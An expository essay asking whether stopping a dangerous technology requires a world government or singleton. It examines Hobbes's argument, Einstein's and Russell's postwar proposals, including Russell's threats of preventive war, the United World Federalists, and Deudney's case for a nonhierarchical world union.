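# Does stopping a dangerous technology require world government or a singleton?

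## What does it mean to say that stopping a technology requires a world authority?

Since 1945 some scientists, philosophers and scholars of international relations have argued that the world cannot count on sovereign states to give up a dangerous technology, and that only an authority above all states could force them to. Most have meant a world government, a political authority that can make binding rules for every state and enforce them. Critics answer that nobody could set up such a government, that it would turn into a tyranny, or that the world can manage without one.

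The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea of a world authority to ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought. Among medieval writers, it focuses on the poet Dante, who saw a world monarch as a way to secure peace. He argued in the early fourteenth century that when two rulers of equal rank have a dispute, a third party must have jurisdiction over both, and that this chain of judges must end in one monarch. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave the idea a more urgent purpose, and in 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons.

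Cold War rivalry had ended most talk of world government by the 1950s. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes how scholars returned to the idea after the Cold War. Thermonuclear war was still a central worry, and climate change and terrorism had been added to it. Sætra's *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022) notes that two philosophers have since written about other dangers, Nick Bostrom about scientific advance in general and Mark Coeckelbergh about climate change and artificial intelligence.

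### The argument in five premises

Few of these writers set out the whole argument step by step. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The technology is so dangerous that one builder anywhere is too many.
2. Some states have strong reasons to build it, or fear that others will.
3. States will not reliably restrain themselves or each other.
4. Only a power superior to every state can make them stop.
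5. Such a power is a world government or a singleton.

"Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whether or not that agency is a government. If all five premises are true, stopping the technology requires a world government or a singleton.

Premise 1 is stronger than it looks. Taken literally, it is false of the atomic bomb, because several states have had one for decades and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The nuclear-era writers believe this luck will run out. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who complained that deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan", which he put at roughly from now until the death of the sun. So for the bomb, the premise should be that several builders are too many if the situation lasts for ever. The literal version holds for a technology whose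 first finished specimen could do the damage. Which version applies depends on the technology, so political theory cannot settle it.

Premise 2 is easy to accept. Some state will nearly always want a technology with military or commercial value. A government that doesn't want to build it may start anyway, out of fear, because it cannot tell whether its neighbour is building it.

Premise 3 depends heavily on the word "reliably". Suppose twenty states could build the technology, and each has a 99 per cent chance of holding back in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty hold back for one year is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. Over ten years it falls to about 13 per cent. If each state's figure is 99.9 per cent, the ten-year chance is 82 per cent, but the chance for a century is still only about 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real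 governments do not decide independently. Still, the example shows why a level of compliance that would be excellent for a fishing treaty could be far too low here.

The same premise is ambiguous. The claim that states will not reliably restrain each other might mean that they have failed to do so under the arrangements tried so far. In that case it does not follow that only a superior power could make them stop, because a better arrangement among equals might. Or the claim might mean that states would fail under *any* arrangement among equals. Then premise 4 follows almost at once, but premise 3 becomes the point in dispute, and examples of broken treaties cannot prove it, however many there are. Much of the disagreement about world government comes from switching between these two readings.

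### The vocabulary of world order

In international relations, *anarchy* is the absence of any authority above states. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, other governments condemned it, imposed sanctions and sent Ukraine equipment, but, as Sætra stresses, no common power could step in and govern the two. The word does not mean disorder, since most states meanwhile went on trading and keeping their treaties with one another. *Hierarchy* is an order in which one authority can command the others. The United States is a hierarchy internally. In 1957, for example, the federal government sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a court's desegregation order that the state's governor had resisted.

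No world government has ever existed, so the examples are plans. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a universal federation with power over armaments. Such a government could be federal and limited. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the minimum requirements: compulsory settlement of disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. A *world state* goes further and holds a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised force. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who uses the term in this sense, thinks such a state is inevitable.

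A *hegemon* is a single state strong enough to impose rules on all the others. Some American writers hoped for a Pax Americana of this sort, but according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the Iraq war wrecked that hope. A hegemon is defective for the five-premise argument because it is superior to every state except itself, so nobody can forbid it the technology that it forbids to others.

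In a *great-power concert*, the strongest states consult and jointly manage threats to order, with no authority above them, as the European powers did after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. A *limited-purpose authority* is an international body with binding powers over one technology or activity and no general power to govern. The failed American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have created one for atomic energy. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has proposed an arrangement he calls *negarchy*, in which the members restrain one another through shared institutions so that none of them rules.

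The limited-purpose authority is a difficult case for premise 5. If it could overrule a great power about one technology, it would be superior to every state in that one matter, and whether to call it a world government is partly a question of words. But it may not be possible to give it enough strength for that task and no more, since a force that could close one kind of factory in any country, against that country's will, could presumably close the other kinds too.

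### Hobbes on sovereigns and states

The reasoning behind premise 4 comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes people with no government over them. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. This equal ability gives them equal hopes, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. The next step in his argument bears most directly on arms races. Because nobody can be sure of anybody else, the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", which means mastering other people first, until no one left is a threat. Even those who would be content with modest power have to join in, because a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake and would soon become stronger than them.

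Hobbes calls this condition a war of every man against every man. He defines war as a known readiness to fight, with no assurance to the contrary, so it doesn't require constant fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days.

Reason tells these people to seek peace, and each of them ought to give up the right to do as he likes if the others will too. But anyone who gives it up alone becomes prey to the rest, and promises do not help, because "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". In the later chapters of *Leviathan*, Hobbes therefore proposes that everyone covenant with everyone else to hand their power and strength to one man or one assembly, whose punishments make it safe to keep one's word. He argues that if a large group could keep the peace without such a power, then so could all mankind, and nobody would need a government anywhere.

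Hobbes also thinks the sovereign's power must be absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that if a government's authority has limits, somebody has to judge when it has overstepped them. That judge either is the real sovereign or has limited authority too, in which case the same problem arises again. World federalists want a limited authority, so they have to reject this part of Hobbes's argument.

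Hobbes never asks kings to submit to a common power, although his argument that individuals should do so seems to apply to kings too. He observes that kings face each other like gladiators, with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, and he calls this a posture of war. But he says that kings protect their subjects' industry by keeping up this posture, so it does not lead to the misery that war between individuals does.

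Lloyd (2013), in *Hobbes Today*, explains what Hobbes assumed about war between states. Hobbes thought small militaries fought such wars on remote battlefields while most people's lives went on as usual. He expected these wars to be rare, because a commonwealth is by definition big enough to make an attacker hesitate. If a conqueror did come, the subjects could transfer their obedience to him and have a government again. Hobbes also allowed that sovereigns could form leagues, which he thought lawful and "profitable for the time they last". These remarks, which Armitage calls "scattered and terse" in *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought* (2006), are too thin to support a whole theory. Where Hobbes does discuss the law of nations, he says that it is the same as the law of nature, with states in the place of individuals.

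So Hobbes exempted states because of facts that have since changed. Lloyd lists the firebombing of cities and the atomic bomb among the reasons Hobbes's confidence now seems naive. Deudney argued in the 1990s that destructive technology had made states as vulnerable as the individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. Sætra extends this argument to world government, and admits that the result is Hobbesian but not Hobbes's own view. The political theorist Charles Beitz had objected that states are too unequal, and the strong ones too safe, for the comparison with individuals to work. Sætra replies that nuclear weapons expose whole states to sudden destruction. If the comparison holds, he thinks it is rational for states to create a world government by covenant or, failing that, through conquest. He prefers an argument that does not need the comparison. He argues that states have no value in themselves,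 and that what matters is whether individuals would be safer under one government than under many.

This removes Hobbes's reason for leaving states without a sovereign, but it does not yet show that states need one as individuals do. Lloyd agrees that the world has changed but still rejects a global sovereign, expecting it to provoke rebellion among people who would die for their religion or their liberty. On Lloyd's reading, the parties to a treaty need assurance that the others will comply, and shifting coalitions of states could provide it by imposing sanctions on cheats.

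This argument has some merit, because the states able to build an advanced technology are usually few, last for generations, and can monitor each other in ways that frightened strangers cannot. But Lloyd's examples include trade disputes, overfishing and fossil fuels, where the other states can punish a cheat afterwards to bring it back into line. If premise 1 is literally true of a technology, they may have no chance to do so. Lloyd adds that a treaty without a sovereign binds only as long as no new cause for doubt arises, and a technology that is easy to hide would constantly give cause for doubt.

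### Necessary in what sense, and for what

According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the American realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. This cannot be right in the strict sense of "logically", because all governments could, without contradiction, keep choosing not to build something even with no authority above them. The claim would be true if "stopping" a technology were defined to require enforcement by a higher authority, but that is only a decision about how to use the word.

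Premise 4 requires that a world authority be necessary in practice, meaning that no arrangement among equals would hold, given how governments behave, what they can hide and what they stand to gain. A case of rivals giving up a weapon they wanted, with no superior to make them, would be evidence against this. How strong that evidence was would depend on how much harm a single cheater could have done. A world authority could also be necessary but impossible to create. Niebuhr and Morgenthau had no idea how the United States and the Soviet Union would ever agree to a world state. If a world authority is both necessary and out of reach, nobody will stop the technology.

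A world authority could be necessary without being sufficient. The 2008 essay claims that only a world government *can* solve such problems, not that it would, and it concedes that even the most effective national governments have not eradicated crime. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports that many liberal theorists think a global leviathan is neither necessary nor sufficient for the aims they care about, such as ending war and global poverty.

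Einstein's world government was to have sole control of offensive weapons. It would have ended the competition between states but kept the weapons itself. People who want nobody to have a technology need an authority that will also deny it to itself, and an authority's superior strength is no reason to expect that it will.

The authority needed to stop a technology depends on how long the halt has to last. A permanent ban has to bind governments that do not exist yet, and it has to survive revolutions and every fall in the cost of building the technology. A delay has to last only until someone has found a defence or worked out how to build the technology safely. Hobbes's view of leagues is relevant to both cases. He thought leagues were worth having while they lasted, but warned that people who unite for one battle or one war fall out again when the common enemy is gone.

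In the example of the twenty states, 99.9 per cent compliance gives a good chance of a ten-year halt and a poor chance of a hundred-year one. A person could therefore think that a ten-year pause comes nowhere near justifying a world government and still believe that a permanent ban is impossible without one. The same calculation applies to the world government, which would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred years if its risk of collapse were 1 per cent each year.

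Finally, the five premises are about states. They suit a technology that only a government has the resources to build, as was true of the first atomic bombs. If a small group could build it, someone has to police individuals, and authority over states may do little to help. A world government could have every feature on Falk's list and still miss a laboratory in a rented building. Nor would a world authority be needed to catch small groups, except where a state could not or would not police its own territory. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* calls for an entity strong enough to stop states, "not to mention subnational groups", from acquiring nuclear arsenals, as if the power to stop states included the power to stop small groups. But a government could be very good at either and useless at the other, because disarming a state takes more force than that state has, while finding a hidden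 group takes close surveillance of ordinary people.

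## Why did the atomic bomb lead Einstein and Russell to world government?

The physicist Albert Einstein and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell were the best known of the first people to argue that the atomic bomb required a world government. At the time, they had to worry only about states. Both had favoured world government before Hiroshima, which convinced them that it was urgent. But they disagreed about how to deal with the Soviet Union.

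### Einstein's plan

Einstein made his case in an article in the Atlantic Monthly of November 1945, ghost-written by the broadcaster Raymond Swing, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. The New Zealand Herald reprinted it as Einstein's *Control of Atomic Bomb*. He said the bomb had not created a new problem. He argued that wars were already inevitable "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power", though he did not claim to know when the next would come, and that the bomb only made them more destructive. He guessed that an atomic war might kill two thirds of humanity, but thought enough thinking people and books would survive to rebuild civilisation.

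If great powers that answer to nobody always end up at war, and the next war will be atomic, then somebody has to take away their armed forces. Einstein hardly defended the first premise. For a fuller case he referred readers to *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), by the Hungarian-born writer Emery Reves. Reves argued from history that tribes, cities and nations fight when they come into contact with no law above them, and stop fighting each other once they share a sovereign. There is a lot of truth in this, but people who share a sovereign sometimes fight too, as in the American Civil War, which killed more Americans than any foreign war has.

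Einstein wanted the United States to give the secret of the bomb to a world government, not to the Soviet Union or the United Nations. He compared giving it to either of them to handing half your money to someone you want as a business partner, who might then use it to set up a rival firm. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should found the world government and commit their whole military strength to it. He wanted the Soviet Union to write the first draft of the constitution, because it did not have the bomb and had the most reason for distrust. One American, one Briton and one Russian would then negotiate the text. He thought six or seven negotiators would probably fail.

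Smaller countries could join afterwards or stay out. This fits Einstein's argument, which concerned only nations with great power, since a small sovereign country such as Switzerland did not threaten others.

The new government would have power over all military matters. It could also intervene in countries where a minority was oppressing the majority and so creating the kind of instability that leads to war. Einstein named Argentina and Spain as examples. He admitted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but he did not think conditions there threatened peace, and he saw no need for any of the three founding countries to change its system of government. Exempting the Soviet Union makes more sense as diplomacy than as principle, since Stalin would never have signed otherwise.

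Einstein feared that a world government would become a tyranny, but he wrote, "I fear still more the coming of another war." He also thought that if states did not create a world government by agreement, a war or a series of wars would leave one power dominating all the others by force. He therefore saw a risk of tyranny either way, and thought the risk was smaller with agreement. His argument holds only if such a war really is coming.

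Einstein also insisted that the world could not reach world government in small steps. He argued that the American monopoly on the bomb would be short, and that if the United States kept the secret while moving slowly, the Soviet Union would conclude that the Americans meant to use the bomb. A month earlier, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) had pointed out in *The Atomic Issue* that nobody could lock the secret away or entrust it to an international commission, because most of the science was already public. If Niebuhr was right, the secret was of little use in bargaining, and the surrender of armies was the part of Einstein's plan that mattered.

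By 1947 Einstein no longer expected the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government together. In *Atomic War or Peace*, also published in the Atlantic, Einstein (1947) blamed both the Americans and the Soviets. The United States had proposed international control of atomic energy (the Baruch Plan) but refused to promise that it would not use the bomb first. The Soviet Union rejected on principle any authority above itself, and he suspected that its leaders feared for the social system that kept them in power. He now wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join a world government and, if it refused, to form one without it.

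Einstein admitted that forming a world government without the Soviet Union was very dangerous, because the Russians could see it as an alliance against them. To reassure them, he proposed that the organisation keep no military secrets and let Soviet observers attend every session. It would not penalise countries for staying out, and the Soviet Union could join at any time. He expected such a varied group of countries to be less likely to start a war than any single state. He also thought that the Russians tended to adapt to things they could no longer prevent.

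Members of the organisation would pool all their forces and keep only local police. Einstein wanted to mix the troops and station them away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done with its regiments. His only democratic requirement was that the people of each country elect its representatives by secret ballot. He hoped to restrict the government to security, though he was not sure it could avoid taking on some economic powers. No member could leave, and he accepted that this might mean civil war. Even if it dealt only with security, a government that held every armed force except the local police would be close to a world state.

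The plan of 1947 is also hard to reconcile with the argument of 1945. If war is inevitable while sovereign nations hold great power, it remains inevitable while the Soviet Union is outside the world government. The philosopher David Blitz makes a related objection in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* He argues that states had given up some sovereignty to international bodies only after major wars, and that a plan that left the biggest problem until last gave them no reason to give up more.

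In 1947 four Soviet scientists, including Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, attacked Einstein's proposals in the Moscow magazine New Times. Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues' *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* argued that "world government" was a flattering name for the supremacy of American capital, and that the Soviet Union had no reason to give up the independence it had fought hard for. Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists published the article for American readers in 1948, together with his reply. Einstein wrote that the four passionately opposed anarchy in the economy but defended it between states with equal passion.

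That was a fair criticism, but it did not address their fear. In a world assembly in 1948, the Soviet Union would have lost nearly every important vote. Russell had recognized this in 1945, when he told the House of Lords that the Russians expected to be on one side of any conflict with everybody else on the other, apparently with good reason.

### Russell and the threat of war

Russell began writing about the bomb three days after Hiroshima, and heard about Nagasaki before he had finished. Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, which the Glasgow paper Forward printed as "The Bomb and Civilization", concluded that either war or civilisation must end. He wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all uranium, take over every existing bomb and factory, and have enough troops to guard them. Russell expected the authority to be too strong to resist,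 so that wars would cease and any revolt would be short, even though its powers sound narrower than those of Einstein's world government.

Russell immediately called all this Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up the means of exterminating the other. As a less desirable possibility, he suggested that the United States use its monopoly to disarm every country outside a close alliance with itself. This might take one or two wars, which he thought America would win quickly. He doubted that Washington would do it, since he thought it respected international justice too much. Failing that, he hoped that one power would come out of the next world war strong enough to keep the peace alone. Russell was therefore prepared from the start to settle for a hegemon, the outcome Einstein hoped to avoid.

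In his speech to the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, Russell argued that nobody could enforce a treaty banning the bomb, and that a state seriously considering war would lose more by obeying it than by breaking it (Hansard 1945). He also saw little hope in giving the bomb to the United Nations as it stood, because whoever held it had to be strong enough to fight a great power. These points are the third and fourth premises of the argument for a world authority. Russell was still fairly hopeful at the time. He thought the Russians could be persuaded that atomic war would destroy them too, and he expected no great war for ten years.

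But Russell had already published a harsher proposal in the magazine Cavalcade in October 1945. He suggested that an American-led confederation invite the Soviet Union to join, and that war would be justified if it still refused after time to consider. This held only if persuasion had failed, the war could be won without exhausting the winners, and the new world government would be democratic and make future wars less likely. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, counts more than a dozen public statements by Russell about Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. In December 1947, for instance, he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance could order Russia to join or face war, and that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

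Russell had been gloomier in private a week or so earlier. When Einstein asked him to alter an article, Russell (1947) replied that the only hope of peace, and a slender one, lay "in frightening Russia". He had favoured appeasement before 1939 and did not want to repeat the mistake.

Perkins thinks a great deal depends on whether Russell expected a threat of war to work. Russell never called for war outright in public, and in September 1945 he told a correspondent that he would not dream of advocating it. Until the end of 1947, he publicly recommended threatening the Russians with war in the belief that they would give in. After the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, he moved toward recommending the threat while expecting it to fail. In March he offered no opinion on whether the Russians would comply, and in May he wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that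 he did not think they would "yield without war".

Russell's most notorious statement came in November 1948, at Westminster School in London. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, he said that if Russia persisted in its present policy, the alternatives were war before it had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He left little doubt that he preferred the first. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied.

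Scholars still disagree about whether to call this preventive war. Blitz rejects the term because Russell wanted the threat to make war unnecessary. He compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, not a prosecutor who asks the court for an execution. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thinks the distinction nearly disappears when the ultimatum demands that a country give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only its armaments and its right to make war, and would have let it keep its socialism.

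Perkins is right about the terms, but Stalin is unlikely to have found them modest. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could leave the Kremlin unable to yield even if it wanted to. As Blitz concedes, Russell never seems to have dealt with this. Russell did accept that a threat might have to be carried out, telling the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Whatever the right label for his policy, it included atomic war if the Soviet Union refused.

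Russell's later accounts are inconsistent. In 1951 he admitted that at the time of the Baruch Plan he had hoped threats would work. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954, and in the 1959 interview Russell said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war and that he did not repent of it. In his autobiography he attributed the earlier denials to a failure of memory and said he had thought Russia very likely to give way. Perkins points out that this was Russell's view from 1945 to 1947, but that in the letter he expected Russia to refuse. Perkins suspects that Russell, who by then was leading a campaign against nuclear weapons, wanted to draw attention away from what the letter said.

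Russell gave up the threat once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, but he kept the goal of world government. Blitz notes that Russell and Einstein were able to work together again on a joint statement in 1955.

### What the world federalists proposed and achieved

While Einstein and Russell argued about Russia, a popular movement was trying to get world government onto the American political agenda. In February 1947, several groups, including Americans United for World Government and World Federalists, merged to form the United World Federalists at a meeting of 327 delegates, according to *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (Flax, 2022).

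According to the historian Joseph Baratta's *The Politics of World Federation*, their model for federation was the change that the United States made in 1787. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could address only the states, and each state had a veto over common decisions about the army and foreign affairs. The Constitution created a government that could make laws for individuals. The federalists thought that the United Nations had the same defect as the Articles. If world law bound individuals, a court could try an official who ordered an illegal weapon without anyone having to bomb his country.

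Trying individual officials in a world court would help when a government was willing to give up its own minister, but it would help less when a great power protected its officials. The court order at Little Rock prevailed because the president had an army that Arkansas could not resist. A world court would need the same kind of backing to enforce its orders against the United States or the Soviet Union.

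The most ambitious plan came from the University of Chicago, where the chancellor, Robert Hutchins, and the literary scholar Giuseppe Antonio Borgese led the Committee to Frame a World Constitution. It published a preliminary draft in March 1948. Borgese wanted a much stronger central power than most federalists did, and Baratta thinks the result would have been close to a unitary state. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn were more cautious in *World Peace through World Law* (1958), which went through three editions by 1966. They proposed rewriting the United Nations Charter so that states would disarm completely, in stages and under inspection, while a world police force replaced their armies.

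The movement's political high point was House Concurrent Resolution 64 of 1949, which asked Congress to declare that American foreign policy should aim to develop the United Nations into a world federation with "definite and limited powers adequate to preserve peace and prevent aggression". It had 111 House sponsors, including John F. Kennedy. Both chambers held hearings on world federation between 1948 and 1950. By March 1950, six states had passed a resolution for a constitutional amendment that would let the United States join a world government, as The Harvard Crimson's *World Federalists Support State Bill* reported from a hearing in Massachusetts.

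These were real achievements for such a young movement, but they bound nobody. A "sense of Congress" resolution has no legal force, and Congress did not pass this one. According to Baratta, the American organisation's membership peaked at 47,000 in 1949, about one American in three thousand. The worldwide movement had 151,000 members in 22 countries.

The movement for world government collapsed mainly because of the Cold War. Every serious plan required Soviet agreement or a way to proceed without it. The Soviet government refused, and the federalists never found a convincing alternative. The Cold War also made their cause look disloyal in the United States. At the Massachusetts hearing, a group of Marine veterans called the federalists traitors. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement* notes that the wider movement against the bomb also weakened after the Korean War began in June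 1950.

The federalists had also disagreed from early on about which countries to unite. The Harvard Crimson (1955) described a split between those who wanted a union of democracies, as the journalist Clarence Streit had proposed, and those who wanted to include every country. The dispute nearly destroyed Streit's organisation, Federal Union, in 1945. A union of democracies would have left out the Soviet Union, the country everybody was worried about, while a universal federation would have needed Soviet consent.

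### Was war inevitable?

Taken literally, Einstein's forecast soon came true. American and Chinese troops were fighting each other in Korea by the end of 1950, and sovereign states have fought many wars since. But his case for world government rested on the war he feared most, one between great powers with atomic weapons, and no such war has happened in the 81 years since Hiroshima.

Some of the movement's other forecasts gave dates. In October 1947 the physicist Leo Szilard (1947) warned that if the trend continued for six months, events would more likely than not slip out of the control of both governments. In The Harvard Crimson's *Three Year Truce Gives Permanent Peace* (1948), Vernon Nash, a vice-president of the United World Federalists, predicted a functioning world government within three years if war could be avoided that long. Neither forecast came true, though the Korean War arguably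 meant that Nash's condition was not met. Einstein and Russell were more careful about dates, and both were right that the American monopoly would be brief, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Russell's ten years also passed without a great war, at least if Korea does not count as one.

An undated forecast is much harder to refute. If the chance of a nuclear war between great powers were 10 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be about 1 in 5,000. At 5 per cent a year it would be under 2 per cent, and at 1 per cent about 44 per cent. So the long peace is strong evidence against the belief that war was only a few years away, but very weak evidence against an annual risk of 1 per cent, which would still make war about 95 per cent likely within three centuries. The record of nuclear near misses suggests that part of the peace may have been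 luck.

However, war is only inevitable if the risk stays above some minimum. If the risk started at 2 per cent a year and halved every decade, the chance of war ever happening would be about one in three. Einstein needed to show that the risk could not fall like this while states remained sovereign, and he didn't. He assumed that the bomb had changed only how destructive war would be, and that governments would be just as ready to fight when it meant losing all their cities. Yet in 1947 he wanted the United States to keep a stockpile to deter an attack. If deterrence works at all, the bomb changed the likelihood of war as well as its destructiveness, and a world of sovereign states might be able to reduce the risk further.

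The failed forecast most weakens the case for haste. Einstein rejected gradual steps because he thought there was no time for them, and Russell was willing to risk a war in the late 1940s because he thought a worse one was coming. If the West had issued the ultimatum and Stalin had refused, millions could have died to prevent a war that has still not taken place. Russell's three alternatives at Westminster School left out a fourth, which Perkins identifies as peaceful coexistence. Russell had suggested something like it himself at the end of his 1945 Cavalcade article. As a less effective substitute for world government, he proposed an American-led alliance that would protect its members while they went without bombs of their own.

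The case for world government as a distant goal holds up better, because a small yearly risk adds up. The long peace also provides very little evidence about whether states will give up a dangerous technology, since the great powers kept building bombs and only refrained from using them. That kind of restraint works only for a weapon that can be stored without doing harm. If the first working example of a technology could do the damage, states would have to restrain themselves before building it. The great powers did not do that with the bomb, which is closer to what Russell and Einstein expected.

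## How does Deudney argue for a world union that is not a world state?

Daniel Deudney accepts most of Einstein's diagnosis. He thinks sovereign states with nuclear weapons will sooner or later use them on each other, and that only some kind of government over the whole planet can prevent it. But he doesn't want that government to be a state. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues for a union whose members restrain one another, with no ruler who holds all the weapons. If this worked, the fourth premise of the argument for a world authority would need rewriting, because the members together could stop any one of them without handing their strength to a separate power.

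### From the city to the planet

Deudney builds his case on what earlier writers said about republics. In an interview, Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, he defines a republic as a political association based on popular sovereignty and marked by "mutual limitations". He assumes that a main purpose of any political association is to protect people's bodies from violence. People are in danger from each other when they have no government and from the government when it is unchecked, so Deudney thinks security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy. Hobbes saw the danger of anarchy clearly and accepted the danger of hierarchy in order to escape it.

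Deudney next explains why anarchy is sometimes harmless. In 1450 the Chinese and Aztec empires had no common government, but this didn't matter to either because neither could reach the other. Deudney calls the degree to which people can do serious violence to each other *violence interdependence*. It depends on weapons, transport, distance and terrain. Without a common government, people live in what he calls a first anarchy, which is intolerable, if violence interdependence is intense, and in a tolerable second anarchy if it is weak. Hobbes's kings were in a second anarchy, with their guns on the frontier and their subjects at work behind it.

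As weapons travel further and faster, second anarchies turn into first ones. Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019) summarises Deudney's history of this process. States have grown in size to keep up with the technology of destruction. Industrial war overwhelmed states the size of France or Germany and left the continent-sized United States and Soviet Union as the dominant powers. The hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile, which can travel from one superpower to the other in about half an hour, then made even a continent too small to protect its people. The area in which anarchy is intolerable is therefore now the whole Earth.

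The real history is less tidy than this. In *The Long View*, a review first published in 2007, John Reilly (2020) argues against the idea that geography determines what kind of regime a place will have. He points out that the mountains and valleys of the Andes, as broken up as Greece, held one of the most centralised empires ever, while India, which looks easy to unite, has a political history more like Europe's than China's. These cases are weaker evidence against Deudney's claim about danger. He argues that states will be very unsafe if they don't unite when anarchy becomes intolerable, not that they must unite.

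By the reasoning of older republican writers, a world republic would be the most likely to end in despotism, because it would be the largest possible. As Reilly explains, they believed that small republics survived only in isolated valleys or on islands, and that republics that expanded needed strong executives, who turned them into monarchies and then despotisms. Venice, the Netherlands and England partly escaped this because they relied on navies, which are less useful than armies for oppressing people at home.

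Deudney gives two reasons why a world union need not become despotic. First, in a negarchy the members restrain one another, which is meant to leave no room for a despot. Second, a world government would have no foreign enemies. Rulers use foreign threats, real or invented, to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, and a government of the whole planet could not plausibly do so. It would also need no army to fight foreign enemies and no powerful executive to command one. Deudney concludes, in a passage Craig quotes from the book, that people could build a "fully nonhierarchical, fully republican, world federal government".

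The second answer is weaker than it looks. Reilly objects that nature can also be an outside threat. According to one theory, the first great river states became despotic because they had to manage water, and he suspects that some people worried about global warming want similar control over the planet. A world government could also treat a member suspected of hiding bombs as an internal enemy. Leaders have used the fear of traitors to justify repression at least as often as the fear of foreigners.

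### The American union as a model

Deudney's main example of negarchy is the United States from the Constitution of 1787 to the outbreak of the Civil War in 1861, which he calls the Philadelphian system. Einstein's contemporaries in the federalist movement also admired the Constitution, but they saw it as founding a government strong enough to enforce its laws. Deudney is more interested in how weak that government was. He doesn't count the union as a real state because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, but its members had given up too much independence for it to be an ordinary system of states.

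Under the Constitution, a state needed the consent of Congress to keep troops or warships in peacetime, make an agreement with another state, or go to war, unless it was invaded or about to be. So the states disarmed towards each other, but each kept a militia and appointed its officers. Congress could call out the militias to enforce federal law or put down an insurrection, so in a serious crisis the union depended on soldiers from the states. The regular army had only about 16,000 men in 1860, roughly one for every two thousand inhabitants.

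The union also had no member big enough to dominate the others. Virginia, the largest, had about 19 per cent of the population in 1790. Later the important balance was between slave and free states, and Congress maintained it for decades by admitting new states in pairs, such as Missouri and Maine.

This arrangement survived a hard test in 1832, when South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders and began raising troops. Congress authorised the president to use force but also lowered the tariff, and the state backed down. Deudney's world union would have to deal with a defiant member in roughly the same way.

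In 1861 the same arrangement failed. Eleven states left, and the war that followed killed about 700,000 people. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes it as the end of the first American system, which had lasted 72 years, since 1789. The great powers have had no union, yet they have now gone nine years longer than that without a nuclear war.

Even if slavery destroyed the American union, a world union would be open to similar quarrels, because it would certainly have members with social systems that the others found threatening or abhorrent, as the United States and the Soviet Union found each other's. Its members would also have less in common than the free and slave states, which shared a language, a revolution and most of their religion.

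The union's design also made the war possible, because the militias meant to protect the states from a tyrannical centre gave the seceding states the beginnings of an army. This problem is hard to avoid, since members with enough force to resist a tyrant also have enough to resist a legitimate order to disarm. The limits on the centre also protected state governments that kept nearly four million people in slavery. Deudney counts violence by governments as a security problem, so he has to count slavery as one too.

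The comparison looks better for Deudney if the alternative is thirteen fully independent states. Alexander Hamilton warned in the eighth *Federalist* paper that separate states would fight, and that constant danger would lead them to build standing armies and give up their liberty. Over the same 72 years Europe had the Napoleonic Wars, which killed millions, while no American state went to war with another. The union did well at reducing war for a long time, but it did not rule war out, and with nuclear weapons a single war could be catastrophic.

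A world state would also face the problem of secession. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, discusses secession as a difficulty for a world state created to remove that threat.

### Nuclear one-worldism without a world state

*Nuclear one-worldism* is the view that nuclear weapons are incompatible with a world of armed sovereign states. Most scholars reject it, and Craig sorts those who do into four groups, all of which would leave states sovereign. The first wants to keep deterrence stable and stop more countries from getting the bomb. The second hopes that governments will come to find nuclear weapons as unthinkable as slavery. The third wants the United States to build enough superiority to win a nuclear war. The fourth, following the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, thinks nuclear weapons prevent war so well that their spread is nothing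 to fear.

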